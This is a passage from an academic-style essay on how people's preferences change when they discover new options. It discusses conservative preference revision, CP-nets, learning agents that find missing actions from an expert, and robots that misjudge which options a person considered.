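- an ambiguous lottery, where they knew the outcomes but not the probabilities

Ma and Schipper tested whether discovering new outcomes changes people's taste for risk by comparing how much their choices shifted between the first and third phases with the shift in a control group. They found no significant differences between the treatments, either in the third phase alone or in the change from the first.

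This finding fits the axiom, but a Bayes factor in favour of no change would support it more strongly. A non-significant difference may mean that tastes stayed the same, or that they shifted by less than the experiment could reliably detect. Ma and Schipper call it "a preliminary result". Mengel and colleagues did find an effect using a different task, so the question remains open.

Both experiments were also an easy test of the axiom in one respect, because the outcomes that participants discovered were amounts of money. Anyone who knows what five euros are worth can immediately judge a prize of eight euros. Turmeric soup, by contrast, is a new kind of thing, and tasting it could change how much someone likes plain soup. A closer test would ask people to rank familiar foods and choose between gambles on them, let them taste an unfamiliar food, and then repeat the questions about the familiar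 ones.

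## Changing preferences as little as possible

When someone changes her mind about two familiar options, some of her other preferences may have to change too. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) gives the example of a woman who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. Her preferences now form a cycle, even though she has learned no new facts and discovered no new restaurants.

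The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains why circular preferences might be a problem, using the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she has A and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can give her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She has then paid thirty cents to end up with the stamp she started with, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

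Conservative revision is one way to remove the cycle in a person's preferences. The person keeps the new preference and changes as few of the old ones as needed to make them all consistent.

### Three ways to reorder the restaurants

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson based his model of preference revision on the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still describes AGM as the "gold standard" for belief change. In AGM, a person who accepts a new claim must end up with consistent beliefs that include it. Suppose someone believes that a café opens every weekday and that today is Friday, and then finds it closed. She has to give up one of the two beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

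Hansson treats a person's preferences as a set of comparisons between pairs of options. She accepts the new comparison and then moves to the consistent set that is closest to her old one. The simplest measure of closeness is the number of comparisons she has to reverse. Three complete orderings put Chinese above Afghan:

| New order | Afghan over Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese | Afghan over Chinese | Reversed |
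|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Kept | Reversed | Reversed | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Reversed | Kept | Reversed | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | 3 |

Counting rules out the last ordering, which reverses everything she used to prefer. It leaves a tie between the other two, one where Chinese rises to the top and one where Afghan drops to the bottom.

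Longer lists produce more ties. In an example from *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan), Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. After reading that bananas are far healthier than apples, she comes to prefer bananas to apples. She could move bananas to the top or apples to the bottom, and either change reverses three comparisons. The ordering pears, bananas, apples, oranges also reverses three. In general, if there are *k* options between the two that switch, *k* + 1 orderings tie for closest to the original.

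### Breaking the tie

Hansson's model breaks ties by giving some comparisons priority. The person first looks for the ordering that changes the prioritised comparisons least, and counts changes to all the comparisons only if that leaves a tie.

Suppose the woman changed her mind because of a superb Chinese dinner. Nothing has happened to make her reconsider the other two restaurants, so it makes sense to keep her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi, and Chinese rises to the top. If a bad Afghan dinner changed her mind, it makes more sense to keep her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese, and Afghan drops to the bottom. To tell these cases apart, a learner needs information about why she changed her mind, in addition to her old ranking and her new preference.

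Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, rank the old comparisons themselves by importance. Belief revision theorists similarly rank beliefs by how hard they are to give up, which *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) calls "epistemic entrenchment". The person starts with the new preference and any old comparisons that don't conflict with it. She then adds back the others, starting with the most important, and skips any that would create a circle. If two comparisons are equally important, she has to add both or neither. In the restaurant case, adding both would create a circle, so she gives up both and is left with Chinese over Afghan and no opinion about where Bangladeshi belongs.

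A gap like this is useful to a learner because it marks a question to ask, but it also loses information. "Chinese over Afghan" is compatible with all three orderings, including the complete reversal that counting had ruled out. No list of comparisons allows exactly the two closest orderings, because Chinese over Afghan is the only comparison they share.

Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, prove that the tie remains under any measure of distance that meets a few natural conditions. Two of these are that the distance between two orderings is the same in both directions and that it doesn't depend on the names of the options. In one of the tied orderings, Afghan drops from the top to the bottom. Reversing that change moves the bottom restaurant to the top, which is exactly what Chinese does in the other ordering, so the two distances must be equal.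 A further condition, that reversing more comparisons always counts as a bigger change, rules out the complete reversal.

### Bradley's rule for a change of taste

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, represents a person's state of mind with numbers instead of a list of comparisons. Each prospect has a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news would be that the prospect is true. His rule, generalised conditioning, covers changes in both. For a pure change of taste, where the probabilities stay the same, Grüne-Yanoff shows that it simplifies to

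$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \left[v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] p(A_i \mid X)$$

Here *v* is the old desirability and *v*\* the new one. The *A*ᵢ are mutually exclusive possibilities whose desirability may have changed, such as dinner at each of the three restaurants, and *X* is any other prospect. The rule spreads the changes to *X* in proportion to how likely each possibility is if *X* is true.

Suppose the woman valued Afghan at 3, Bangladeshi at 2 and Chinese at 1, and Chinese has now risen to 4. A friend invites her to dinner, and she thinks there is a 70% chance the friend will pick the Chinese restaurant. The value of accepting rises by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. This assumes that the change affects only how much she likes the restaurants, and not what the friend's company adds at each of them. Bradley requires this stability in conditional preferences, but allows that it may not always hold and that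 the rule may apply only where it does.

The rule is consistent with all three orderings. If *X* is dinner at the Bangladeshi restaurant, the probability of that restaurant given *X* is 1 and the probability of the others is 0. The equation then reduces to *v*\*(Bangladeshi) = *v*\*(Bangladeshi), which is true whatever the new value is. She could raise Chinese to 4, lower Afghan to 0, or swap their values, and each change gives a different ordering.

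One can defend Bradley by saying that his rule was meant to start from the new values, not to supply them. Someone who has just eaten at all three restaurants may know how much she liked each one. Grüne-Yanoff replies that preference change often starts with a single comparison. If he changes his mind about two of the 23 items on his usual lunch menu, he wants to know what this means for the rest, and Bradley's rule can help only after he has valued all 23.

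A preference learner is often in the same position, because it observes a choice between two options. If it gives each restaurant a separate score and adjusts the scores in small steps to make the latest choice more probable, then under the standard choice rule each step raises Chinese and lowers Afghan by the same amount. If Afghan starts at 3, Bangladeshi at 2 and Chinese at 1, the three scores meet at 2. If the learner keeps going without refitting her earlier choices, it ends with Chinese first, Bangladeshi second and Afghan last, which is a complete reversal and the one ordering that conservative revision excludes.

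### Measuring closeness with values

Grüne-Yanoff considers two ways to add a measure of closeness to Bradley's model. One counts the options that need a new value. The other, which Bradley suggested to him, puts the old and new values on a common scale and adds up how much each value changes.

With three restaurants, counting the options that need a new value gives one, one and two for the three orderings in the table, which agrees with counting reversals. The total movement is the same for all three orderings. If the values stay at 3, 2 and 1, moving Chinese to the top shifts it by 2 and the other two down by 1 each, a total of 4. Swapping Chinese and Afghan, which reverses the whole order, shifts each by 2, also a total of 4. Grüne-Yanoff counts this against using total movement as the measure, since a complete reversal seems the bigger change.

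His next case adds a fourth option, here a Dutch restaurant, at the bottom of the ranking. The woman again comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, and twelve orderings are now possible. The table shows five of them, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. The movements are given before rescaling. Each reversed comparison counts once here, whereas Grüne-Yanoff counts it twice.

| New order | Comparisons reversed | Options given a new value | Total movement |
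|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, Dutch | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, Dutch | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, Dutch | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Dutch, Afghan | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Dutch, Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 6 | 3 | 8 |

If we count how many options get new values, dropping Afghan below Dutch looks like a small change, because only Afghan moves. But nothing in the story gave her a reason to prefer Dutch to Afghan. If we measure total movement, swapping Chinese and Afghan looks like a small change, even though it reverses three comparisons. Only the top two orderings are closest on every measure. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons works best, and that the other two measures are reliable only where they agree.

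This conclusion rests on his intuitions about simplified cases and on the assumption that the effort of changing one's mind depends on how many comparisons change. He grants that the other measures would be plausible if people stored values rather than comparisons. For a learner, the best measure is the one that predicts how its principal's preferences change, and finding it would take experiments.

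His last case distinguishes a preference someone holds from one that merely follows from their other preferences. Two diners, Ana and Ben, prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. Ana has also compared Afghan with Chinese and prefers Afghan, while Ben has no view on that pair. Both then come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. Ben can accept both changes, but Ana's preferences now form a circle, so she must give up either Chinese over Bangladeshi or Afghan over Chinese. A single set of scores can't represent this difference, because it ranks Afghan against Chinese for both diners from the start. A learner would have to record which comparisons its principal made and which it inferred.

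### Reasons for conservatism, and whether a machine shares them

Grüne-Yanoff defends preference conservatism, the principle that a person who prefers A to B is justified in keeping that preference if it is consistent with her other preferences, until it is defeated. A preference is defeated when she has reasons against holding it that are at least as good as her reasons for holding it, and she could drop it and remain consistent.

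In one of Grüne-Yanoff's examples, the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. A diner who comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one may therefore have a reason to prefer it to the Bangladeshi one too. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this favours the complete reversal. But the ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts Chinese first, and it keeps her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. The shared chef therefore seems more like a reason to break the tie in favour of this ranking than a reason to abandon conservatism.

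He gives three justifications for the principle, all about people revising their own preferences. The first is that revision takes effort. A person has to work out what else must change and then live by the result, which is hard if the old preference comes from appetite or addiction. A machine has no appetites to overcome, and the revision usually takes little computation. Alechina and colleagues give a method for removing one preference with the fewest other losses, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of options. Removing a set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and a large batch of corrections could still take a long time to compute.

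The difficulty of changing her mind still matters for predicting what the principal will prefer. If she finds it hard, she has probably changed her mind as little as possible. She may also have left her preferences inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between boxes that each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ornament, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, with nothing else to separate each pair. Her preferences form a cycle, and a learner that made them consistent would attribute to her a change of mind she never had.

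Grüne-Yanoff's second justification is that preferences preserve the conclusions of past reasoning, even when someone has forgotten why she prefers one restaurant to another. This may matter more for a machine, which often never had her reasons and would have to take up her time to replace the data. Suppose it has recorded her choosing Afghan over Bangladeshi twenty times and Bangladeshi over Chinese once. Moving Chinese to the top contradicts one of those choices, while moving Afghan to the bottom contradicts twenty. The record can therefore provide a basis for choosing between these changes, which the ranking alone does not. But the twenty dinners show how strong the evidence is for her old preference, not how firmly she holds it now. A machine can also keep the records and their dates while changing the ranking, whereas a person who has forgotten her reasons has only the preference left.

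The third justification is that stable preferences support a person's identity and her long-term plans. The machine's model of the woman is not part of her identity, and if her tastes have changed, keeping the model stable only makes it wrong. Planning is a better reason, because a system that has booked a month of dinners shouldn't cancel them all over one remark, although it could honour the bookings without keeping an outdated ranking. Small revisions also make the system easier to correct, because she can foresee what will happen when she tells it that she now prefers Chinese food to Afghan.

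Conservative revision, then, is most useful to a machine as a provisional guess, which the learner can check in this example with at most two questions. It can first ask whether she now prefers Bangladeshi or Chinese. If she answers Bangladeshi, only one ordering is possible. If she answers Chinese, conservative revision predicts that she still prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi, and a second question would show whether she does.

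### When the list of options changes

Hansson's model also covers a person who adds an option to her list. None of her old comparisons has to change, so the most conservative response is to keep them all and place the new option among the old ones. Splitting an old option is harder to handle, because it changes which comparisons there are to count.

Suppose the woman learns to tell Sichuan, Cantonese and Hunan food apart, and the Chinese restaurant serves all three. She used to rank all three below Bangladeshi, and now she ranks them all above Afghan. Moving the three Chinese cuisines to the top reverses six comparisons, three with Afghan and three with Bangladeshi. Moving Afghan to the bottom reverses only four. This breaks the tie, so conservative revision now requires her to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan, although learning about Chinese regional cooking gave her no reason to. A learner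 could count each Chinese cuisine as a third of an option, but it would then need some basis for the weights. The example illustrates Steele and Stefánsson's complaint that "smallest change" has no general meaning when awareness grows.

The entry "fish over soup" has the same problem, because the count depends on whether turmeric soup is a new option or part of the old "soup". Reordering fish and soup also can't express a preference that depends on the newly discovered ingredient. Conservative revision doesn't guarantee cautious action either, since a system could preserve every old comparison and still serve her a dish she has never judged.

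## Preferences held as defaults that can be withdrawn

A meal-planning system could store "fish over soup" as a default, which it follows until it learns something that conflicts with it. Logicians call such a preference defeasible. People treat many general statements this way. Someone can say that the bus comes every ten minutes without listing exceptions such as strikes, snow and Christmas Day, and needn't retract the statement when it snows. Likewise, the system wouldn't need a list of everything that could make soup better than fish. The woman couldn't have written such a list before she discovered turmeric.

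Cadilhac and colleagues developed a formal model of such preferences, partly because of games like The Settlers of Catan. Players in these games can attach any conditions to the trades they offer, so nobody can list all possible moves in advance. Like Hansson's model, theirs changes as few old preferences as possible, but it also records which preferences depend on which.

### A graph of preferences

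The model builds on conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which Boutilier and colleagues set out in 2004. A CP-net has one variable for each feature of an outcome. An arrow from one variable to another means that the person's preference about the second depends on the value of the first, called its parent. Each variable also has a table that lists her preference about that variable for every combination of its parents' values.

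In Cadilhac and colleagues' example, a traveller flying from Paris to Hong Kong would rather fly by day than overnight. She prefers a flight with a stop if she flies by day and a nonstop one if she flies overnight. The only arrow goes from the time of travel to the number of stops.

Two rules turn these three statements into a ranking of all four flights. A flight that violates fewer statements is better. If two flights violate the same number, the one that violates a preference on which others depend is worse.

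| Flight, best first | Statements it violates |
|---|---|
| Day, with a stop | None |
| Day, nonstop | A stop is better by day |
| Night, nonstop | Day is better than night |
| Night, with a stop | Day is better than night; nonstop is better at night |

The second rule determines the order of the two middle flights. The reduction in statements is small here but grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes, but a CP-net needs at most 20 statements if each feature depends on at most one other.

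A CP-net records the order of preferences but not their strength. Cadilhac and colleagues note that any CP-net fits infinitely many utility functions, so a system that has to choose between risky plans needs more information than the net contains.

### Leaving gaps and filling them by default

A system rarely knows someone's complete CP-net, so Cadilhac and colleagues let it store a partial one, which is a list of statements that many complete CP-nets could satisfy. If the system knows only that the traveller prefers day flights, it leaves the two day flights unranked rather than recording that she likes them equally.

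When the system has to predict what she will do, it fills each gap in her recorded preferences by assuming she is indifferent. This assumption is also a default. If she later chooses a day flight with a stop, the system adds that preference without having to withdraw a recorded one. A preference learner should record the gap separately from the assumption, so that it can still ask her about the gap.

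Beliefs can override preferences in two ways in this model. Suppose someone prefers driving to the shops to taking the bus, and then hears that all the car parks are full. With made-up numbers, a shopping trip is worth 10 to her by car and 6 by bus. Her chance of completing the trip by car falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while her chance by bus stays at 0.9. The expected value of driving therefore drops from 9 to 3, against 5.4 for the bus. Under one of Cadilhac and colleagues' rules, she would normally replace "car over bus" with "bus over car". She could also keep her preference for driving and ignore any outcome she believes she can't reach. The second option seems safer for a preference learner, because her preference for driving will still be on record when the car parks empty.

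Cadilhac and colleagues also considered a way to avoid withdrawing preferences. Each preference could apply only in some unspecified context, so that "fish over soup" holds in context C, "soup over fish" holds in context D, and the two never conflict. But a system can't use either preference to plan dinner unless it can determine whether C or D applies tonight, and Cadilhac and colleagues know of no plausible and efficient way to relate such contexts to each other.

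### Which preferences to give up first

When a new preference arrives, the system first checks whether it conflicts with the old ones or with anything that follows from them. If it doesn't, the system adds it and changes nothing else. If it does, the system takes these steps:

1. It finds the ways of changing the old statements that would make room for the new one, and keeps those that change the fewest statements.
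2. If several are left, it favours those that change preferences further down the graph.
3. If there is still a tie, it keeps only the old statements on which the remaining candidates agree.
4. It adds the new preference.

The second step assigns each variable a preference surrender value. A variable with no parents has a value of 0, and any other variable has a value one higher than the highest among its parents. The person first gives up preferences about the variables with higher values. In the flight example, the time of travel has a value of 0 and the number of stops has a value of 1. If the traveller could restore consistency by giving up either her preference for day flights or her preference for a stop on them, she would give up the one about stops.

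This gives conservative revision a way to break ties without a separate ranking of importance, but it can't help when the conflict lies within a single variable. Cadilhac and colleagues' first worked example has the same form as the choice between Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants. All three options are values of one variable, so they have the same surrender value, and the system keeps only the new preference, as in Haret and Wallner's model.

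A preference's place in the graph may also be a poor guide to how firmly someone holds it. Suppose a diner slightly prefers Thai restaurants to Italian ones and, at Thai restaurants, insists on peanut-free dishes because of an allergy. The preference about peanuts depends on the choice of restaurant, so the model would withdraw it first. A learner should therefore use the graph to break a tie only if it has no better evidence about what matters to the person.

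### What happens to "fish over soup"

Cadilhac and colleagues' diner starts with two preferences, coffee over tea and fish over soup. If all she discovers is chocolate, and her liking for it has nothing to do with her other tastes, the system adds a preference for chocolate and keeps everything else. Suppose instead that she discovers both turmeric and wine. The model then gives these results:

| Choice | Before | After | Result |
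|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | Coffee over tea | Coffee over tea | Persists |
| Meal, without turmeric | Fish over soup | Fish over soup | Persists |
| Meal, with turmeric | Fish over soup | Soup over fish | Withdrawn and replaced |
| Turmeric | – | Turmeric over no turmeric | Added |
| Wine with fish | – | White over red | Added |
| Wine with soup | – | Red over white | Added |

Discovering wine doesn't change any old preference, because her choice of wine depends on the meal and not the other way round. Discovering turmeric does, because her choice of meal now depends on it. The system withdraws "fish over soup" as a general statement but keeps it for the case where there is no turmeric. If she later said that she prefers soup even without turmeric, the two statements about meals would reduce to "soup over fish", and the system would be recording an ordinary change of taste.

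The system reasonably assumes that the old entry covered meals without the new ingredient, since those were the only meals the woman had in mind. It can withdraw this assumption too. But Cadilhac and colleagues don't show that the assumption is usually right. They support it with worked examples and proofs, not data on how people's preferences change.

Their CP-net also works only if "turmeric" means that there is turmeric in the house. If a meal planner took it to mean that there is turmeric in the dish, it would put turmeric on her fish, which she dislikes. Fish with turmeric violates one dependent preference, while plain fish violates the preference for turmeric itself, so the planner would rank fish with turmeric higher under the two ranking rules. To represent her tastes about what is in the dish, the graph would need a loop, with her choice of meal depending on turmeric and her choice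 of turmeric depending on the meal. The standard method for finding the best outcome works only for graphs without loops.

### Agents that learn what they are missing from an expert

The preference model describes how to revise preferences after a discovery, but not how a system makes the discovery. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) built simulated agents that use their actions, rewards and conversations with an expert to find out what they have overlooked. In their main example, an agent grows barley. At first it knows about grain, fertiliser, soil and rain, and knows that its reward depends on the crop's yield and protein content. It doesn't know that fungus or fungicide exists.

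The agent can discover a new action when the expert interrupts. She does this only if the agent has been performing badly for a while and she knows of something better. For example, she might say that the agent would have done better to use pesticide.

The agent can discover that its reward function is missing something when two harvests have the same yield and protein content but earn different rewards. No function of yield and protein alone can explain the difference, so the agent asks the expert what else affects its reward. The expert might answer that bad publicity does.

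In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), the agent draws two conclusions from each piece of advice. It permanently concludes that the recommended action exists and matters in at least some situations, and it assumes by default that the action is better in every situation that looks the same to it. If later advice contradicts the default, the agent withdraws it, keeps the permanent conclusion, and asks what was different. The answer can reveal a missing variable that caused the agent to misunderstand the advice.

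A meal planner could work the same way. On Monday the woman tells it soup would have been better than fish, and on Thursday she tells it the opposite. The two evenings look identical in its records, so it asks her what was different, and she says there was turmeric in the house on Monday.

After discovering a variable, the agent has to fit it into what it already believes about causes. Let *S* be a set of variables that might directly affect the yield, *P*(*S*) the agent's credence that these are exactly the right ones, and *Z* the new variable. The main step of the update is

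$$P'(S) = (1-\rho)\,P(S), \qquad P'(S \cup \{Z\}) = \rho\,P(S)$$

*ρ* is small, usually 0.1, because the agent favours simple explanations. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that only fertiliser affects the yield and 0.4 that fertiliser and rain both do. When it learns about fungus, these credences fall to 0.54 and 0.36. It gives 0.06 to the explanation that fertiliser and fungus affect the yield, and 0.04 to the explanation that all three do. The two old explanations keep their ratio of 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

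Because the agent doesn't know which past harvests had fungus, it also discards its old observations and keeps only the conclusions it drew from them. It could have used the full record to judge explanations without fungus and only the new harvests to judge those with it, but scores based on different amounts of data tend to favour the explanation tested on less. In the 2018 simulations, the agent's old estimates of how likely each effect is count for about as much as 20 new observations, however many harvests they were based on. A new action is easier to handle, since the agent can assume it never used fungicide before hearing of it.

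Innes and Lascarides prove that such an agent eventually performs almost as well as possible, however little it knew at first. As the number of trials grows without limit, its policy error, the average reward it loses by not following the best policy, settles at or below the level that the expert tolerates. While the error is above that level, the expert keeps giving advice, which keeps revealing missing actions or causing misunderstandings that reveal missing variables. The proof assumes that the agent considers every possible set of causes, whereas the simulated agents ignored unlikely ones to save time.

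An expert who tolerates more mistakes leaves the agent less aware. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to tasks with several steps. In one of them, a robot fetches coffee and gets wet if it rains. When the expert was tolerant, the robot never learned that it could take an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough without one.

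### Keeping or discarding earlier conclusions

Innes and colleagues also used the 2018 simulations to test whether it helps agents to carry over old conclusions. They generated ten random decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. The agents started aware of one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 trials and messages. The table gives the agents' final policy error, averaged over 100 runs, for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

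| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never expanded its first model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Expanded it but discarded earlier conclusions | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Expanded it and kept earlier conclusions (standard) | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knew all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping earlier conclusions reduced the final error by more than half on one problem and by a third on the other. Expanding the model at all made a bigger difference than keeping the conclusions.

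The advantage of keeping conclusions is less clear-cut than these figures suggest. On the best problem, the two agents that expanded their models earned almost the same total reward, 70,043 for the one that kept its conclusions and 70,079 for the one that didn't. The agent that kept them also discovered more of the variables, 19 on average against 17, because it more often reached a point where it had to ask the expert a question, so some of its advantage may have come from asking more questions.

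In later simulations of problems with up to 36 variables, Innes and Lascarides also found that agents that kept their conclusions reached good performance sooner. The same was true of the coffee robot and of a factory task with 774,144 combinations of states and actions. In these two tasks, the agent also kept its old estimates of each state's value, and assumed that a newly discovered factor didn't affect them until the agent had evidence that it did.

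The agent's early model was incomplete, but the world and its true reward function never changed, so all of these tests favoured keeping old conclusions. The simulations therefore support keeping old preferences when a discovery only adds to them, but provide no evidence about cases where the discovery changes what the principal wants.

### When discoveries dry up

An agent without an expert has to make discoveries by exploring. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) had already worked out when exploring is enough for an agent to learn to do nearly as well as one that knew all the actions from the start. Their agent knows that there may be actions it is unaware of, and it can use a turn to look for one.

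The answer depends on how fast the chance of a discovery falls with each failed attempt. Suppose one useful action is left to find, and the chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The chance that the agent still hasn't found it after *t* attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

The agent has a 45% chance of finding the action within ten attempts, and its chance stays below 50% however many attempts it makes. If its chances on successive attempts were instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it would have a 99% chance of finding the action within 99 attempts.

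Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act nearly optimally if the chances for successive attempts add up to infinity, but generally can't if the sum is finite. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn this in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable. If the sum grows much more slowly, the time needed can be exponential.

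The same reasoning suggests a risk for a meal planner. If the woman picks a random dish from a long menu once a month, her chance of coming across turmeric soup stays the same, and she will almost certainly find it eventually. If the planner keeps serving what she already likes, her chance may fall so fast that she never finds it.

Halpern and colleagues take the chances of discovery as given, but a real agent would have to estimate them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that knows its beliefs may be incomplete but can't identify what is missing. The agent estimates how likely each action is to surprise it, updates that estimate as it learns, and makes a best guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable. This gives it a reason to explore, but the guess is hard to justify, for much the same reason that Paul thinks people can't assign values to transformative experiences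 in advance.

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study agents that have a fixed set of actions but can reach unknown states. They describe their model as the first mathematical treatment of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, although both Halpern and colleagues and Innes and Lascarides address closely related problems. When the agent reaches a new state, it initially gives that state the average value of the states it already knows.

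Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per episode still shrinks towards zero, but unawareness adds a term to their upper bound on the total loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is √(*HS*/*A*) times the bound's main term, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. With 10 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, it is about 32 times as large. The guaranteed performance could therefore be much worse for an agent with unknown states, even though its losses grow at the same rate over time.

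The proof also requires a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known one. That may be sensible for Zhu and colleagues' example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet, but the best discoveries break the condition, as the woman's dinner shows. If bread, plain soup and fish are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her, turmeric soup would start at the average, 1, although it is really worth 3.

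### When the adviser is still discovering

The learning agents of Innes and Lascarides start out unaware, but the expert who advises them knows every action, every variable and the true reward function, and she never makes a mistake. A preference learner is instead advised by its principal, who is still discovering what she wants. This difference undermines the method in three ways.

Unlike the expert, who can always name what is missing, the principal may not be able to. For example, if the woman enjoyed one soup far more than another and the system asked her why, she couldn't have said "turmeric" before she knew what turmeric was.

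Contradictory advice also no longer proves that a variable is missing if preferences can change. The agents can infer a missing variable because the expert is always right and the reward function is fixed. If the woman recommends fish in March and soup in June, the two evenings may have differed in some relevant way, or her tastes may have changed. If her tastes changed, a system that assumed a missing variable would search for one that doesn't exist.

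Finally, the guarantee depends on the expert noticing that the agent could do better. A woman who has never heard of turmeric soup has no reason to correct a system that serves her fish she likes. She could be completely satisfied and stop making corrections, even if she would much prefer a dish that neither she nor the system has considered.

Innes and Lascarides planned to allow for experts who make mistakes. That would cover wrong answers about things the expert knows of, but a principal who is unaware of some options or outcomes can answer sincerely and carefully and still leave out what matters most to her.

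*SIL* (2025) describes a robot system in which the robot and its user both adapt as they interact, unlike the "master-apprentice" model, in which teaching goes only one way. The tests covered 350 interactions, 50 of them about learning a user's preferences, and compared the system with a language model that had no memory and didn't adapt. They included ambiguous instructions, memory and clarifying questions, which a system would also need to handle with a principal who is still making discoveries. But a robot can adapt well to a user's known preferences without being prepared for her to find new ones.

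A more modest change would be to treat the principal's answers as defaults too. If the woman says she cares only about the taste and cost of dinner, the system can plan on that basis. It should record that her answer covers only the considerations she had in mind that day, and ask again when she reacts to a meal in a way that taste and cost can't explain.

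## Inferring preferences from people who did not see every option

A learner that is wrong about which options someone considered can mistake an option she never noticed, like the turmeric soup on the menu, for one she rejected. Freedman and colleagues call this choice set misspecification.

In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One has flashy packaging and a high price. The other looks dull, costs less and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

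### How one unseen pack changes the inference

An example with made-up utilities, using the standard choice rule with β set to 1, shows how large the mistake can be. The learner considers two hypotheses. If the shopper values quantity, the cheap pack is worth 2 to her and the flashy one 0. If she values packaging, the utilities are reversed. The learner starts by treating the hypotheses as equally likely, then sees her buy the flashy pack.

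| What the learner assumes she saw | Chance of this purchase if she values packaging | Chance if she values quantity | New credence in "values packaging" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both packs | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Only the flashy pack | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Either, with even odds | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The second row is correct, because someone who wants peanuts and sees only one pack will buy it regardless of her other preferences. The third row applies when the learner's data doesn't show what she saw. The learner then averages the chances in the first two rows and can draw only a weak conclusion about her preferences.

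Further purchases make the difference much larger. Suppose she buys the flashy pack ten times and either sees the cheap one every time or never does. For a learner that assumes she saw both, the odds that she values packaging are about 485 million to 1. The undecided learner's credence that she values packaging falls from 0.63 to 0.56, because even a shopper who likes packaging would probably have picked the cheap pack once or twice if she had known about it. Its credence that she never saw the cheap pack rises to 0.88. The fall in its credence that she values packaging depends on how noisy her choices are. If β is 3, a shopper who likes packaging could easily buy the flashy pack every time, and that credence stays at about two thirds.

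### Which mistakes do the most harm

Freedman and colleagues sorted these mistakes into five classes and tested them on simulated robots. Each robot watched a simulated person demonstrate one route across a grid with patches of lava, and inferred how much she minded lava and long journeys. She always demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's own route was for her than the route it would have taken had it known her choice set. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

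| Class | The robot's assumed choice set | Had she considered the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she never considered | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she never considered | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. But maximum regret was 24.7 in B3, compared with 1.6 in B2.

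In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. In one example, she had only two routes in mind, both bad, and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she had chosen from a set that included this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route she had rejected. Her route was the worst in that set, so the robot concluded that she wanted long journeys through lava.

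A learner whose list includes every option a person considered usually avoids inferring the reverse of her preferences, because the list then contains at least one option worse than her choice. The exception is a person who considered only one option, like the shopper. If the shopper values quantity, she bought the worse of the two packs on the learner's list, so the learner infers the opposite of what she prefers.

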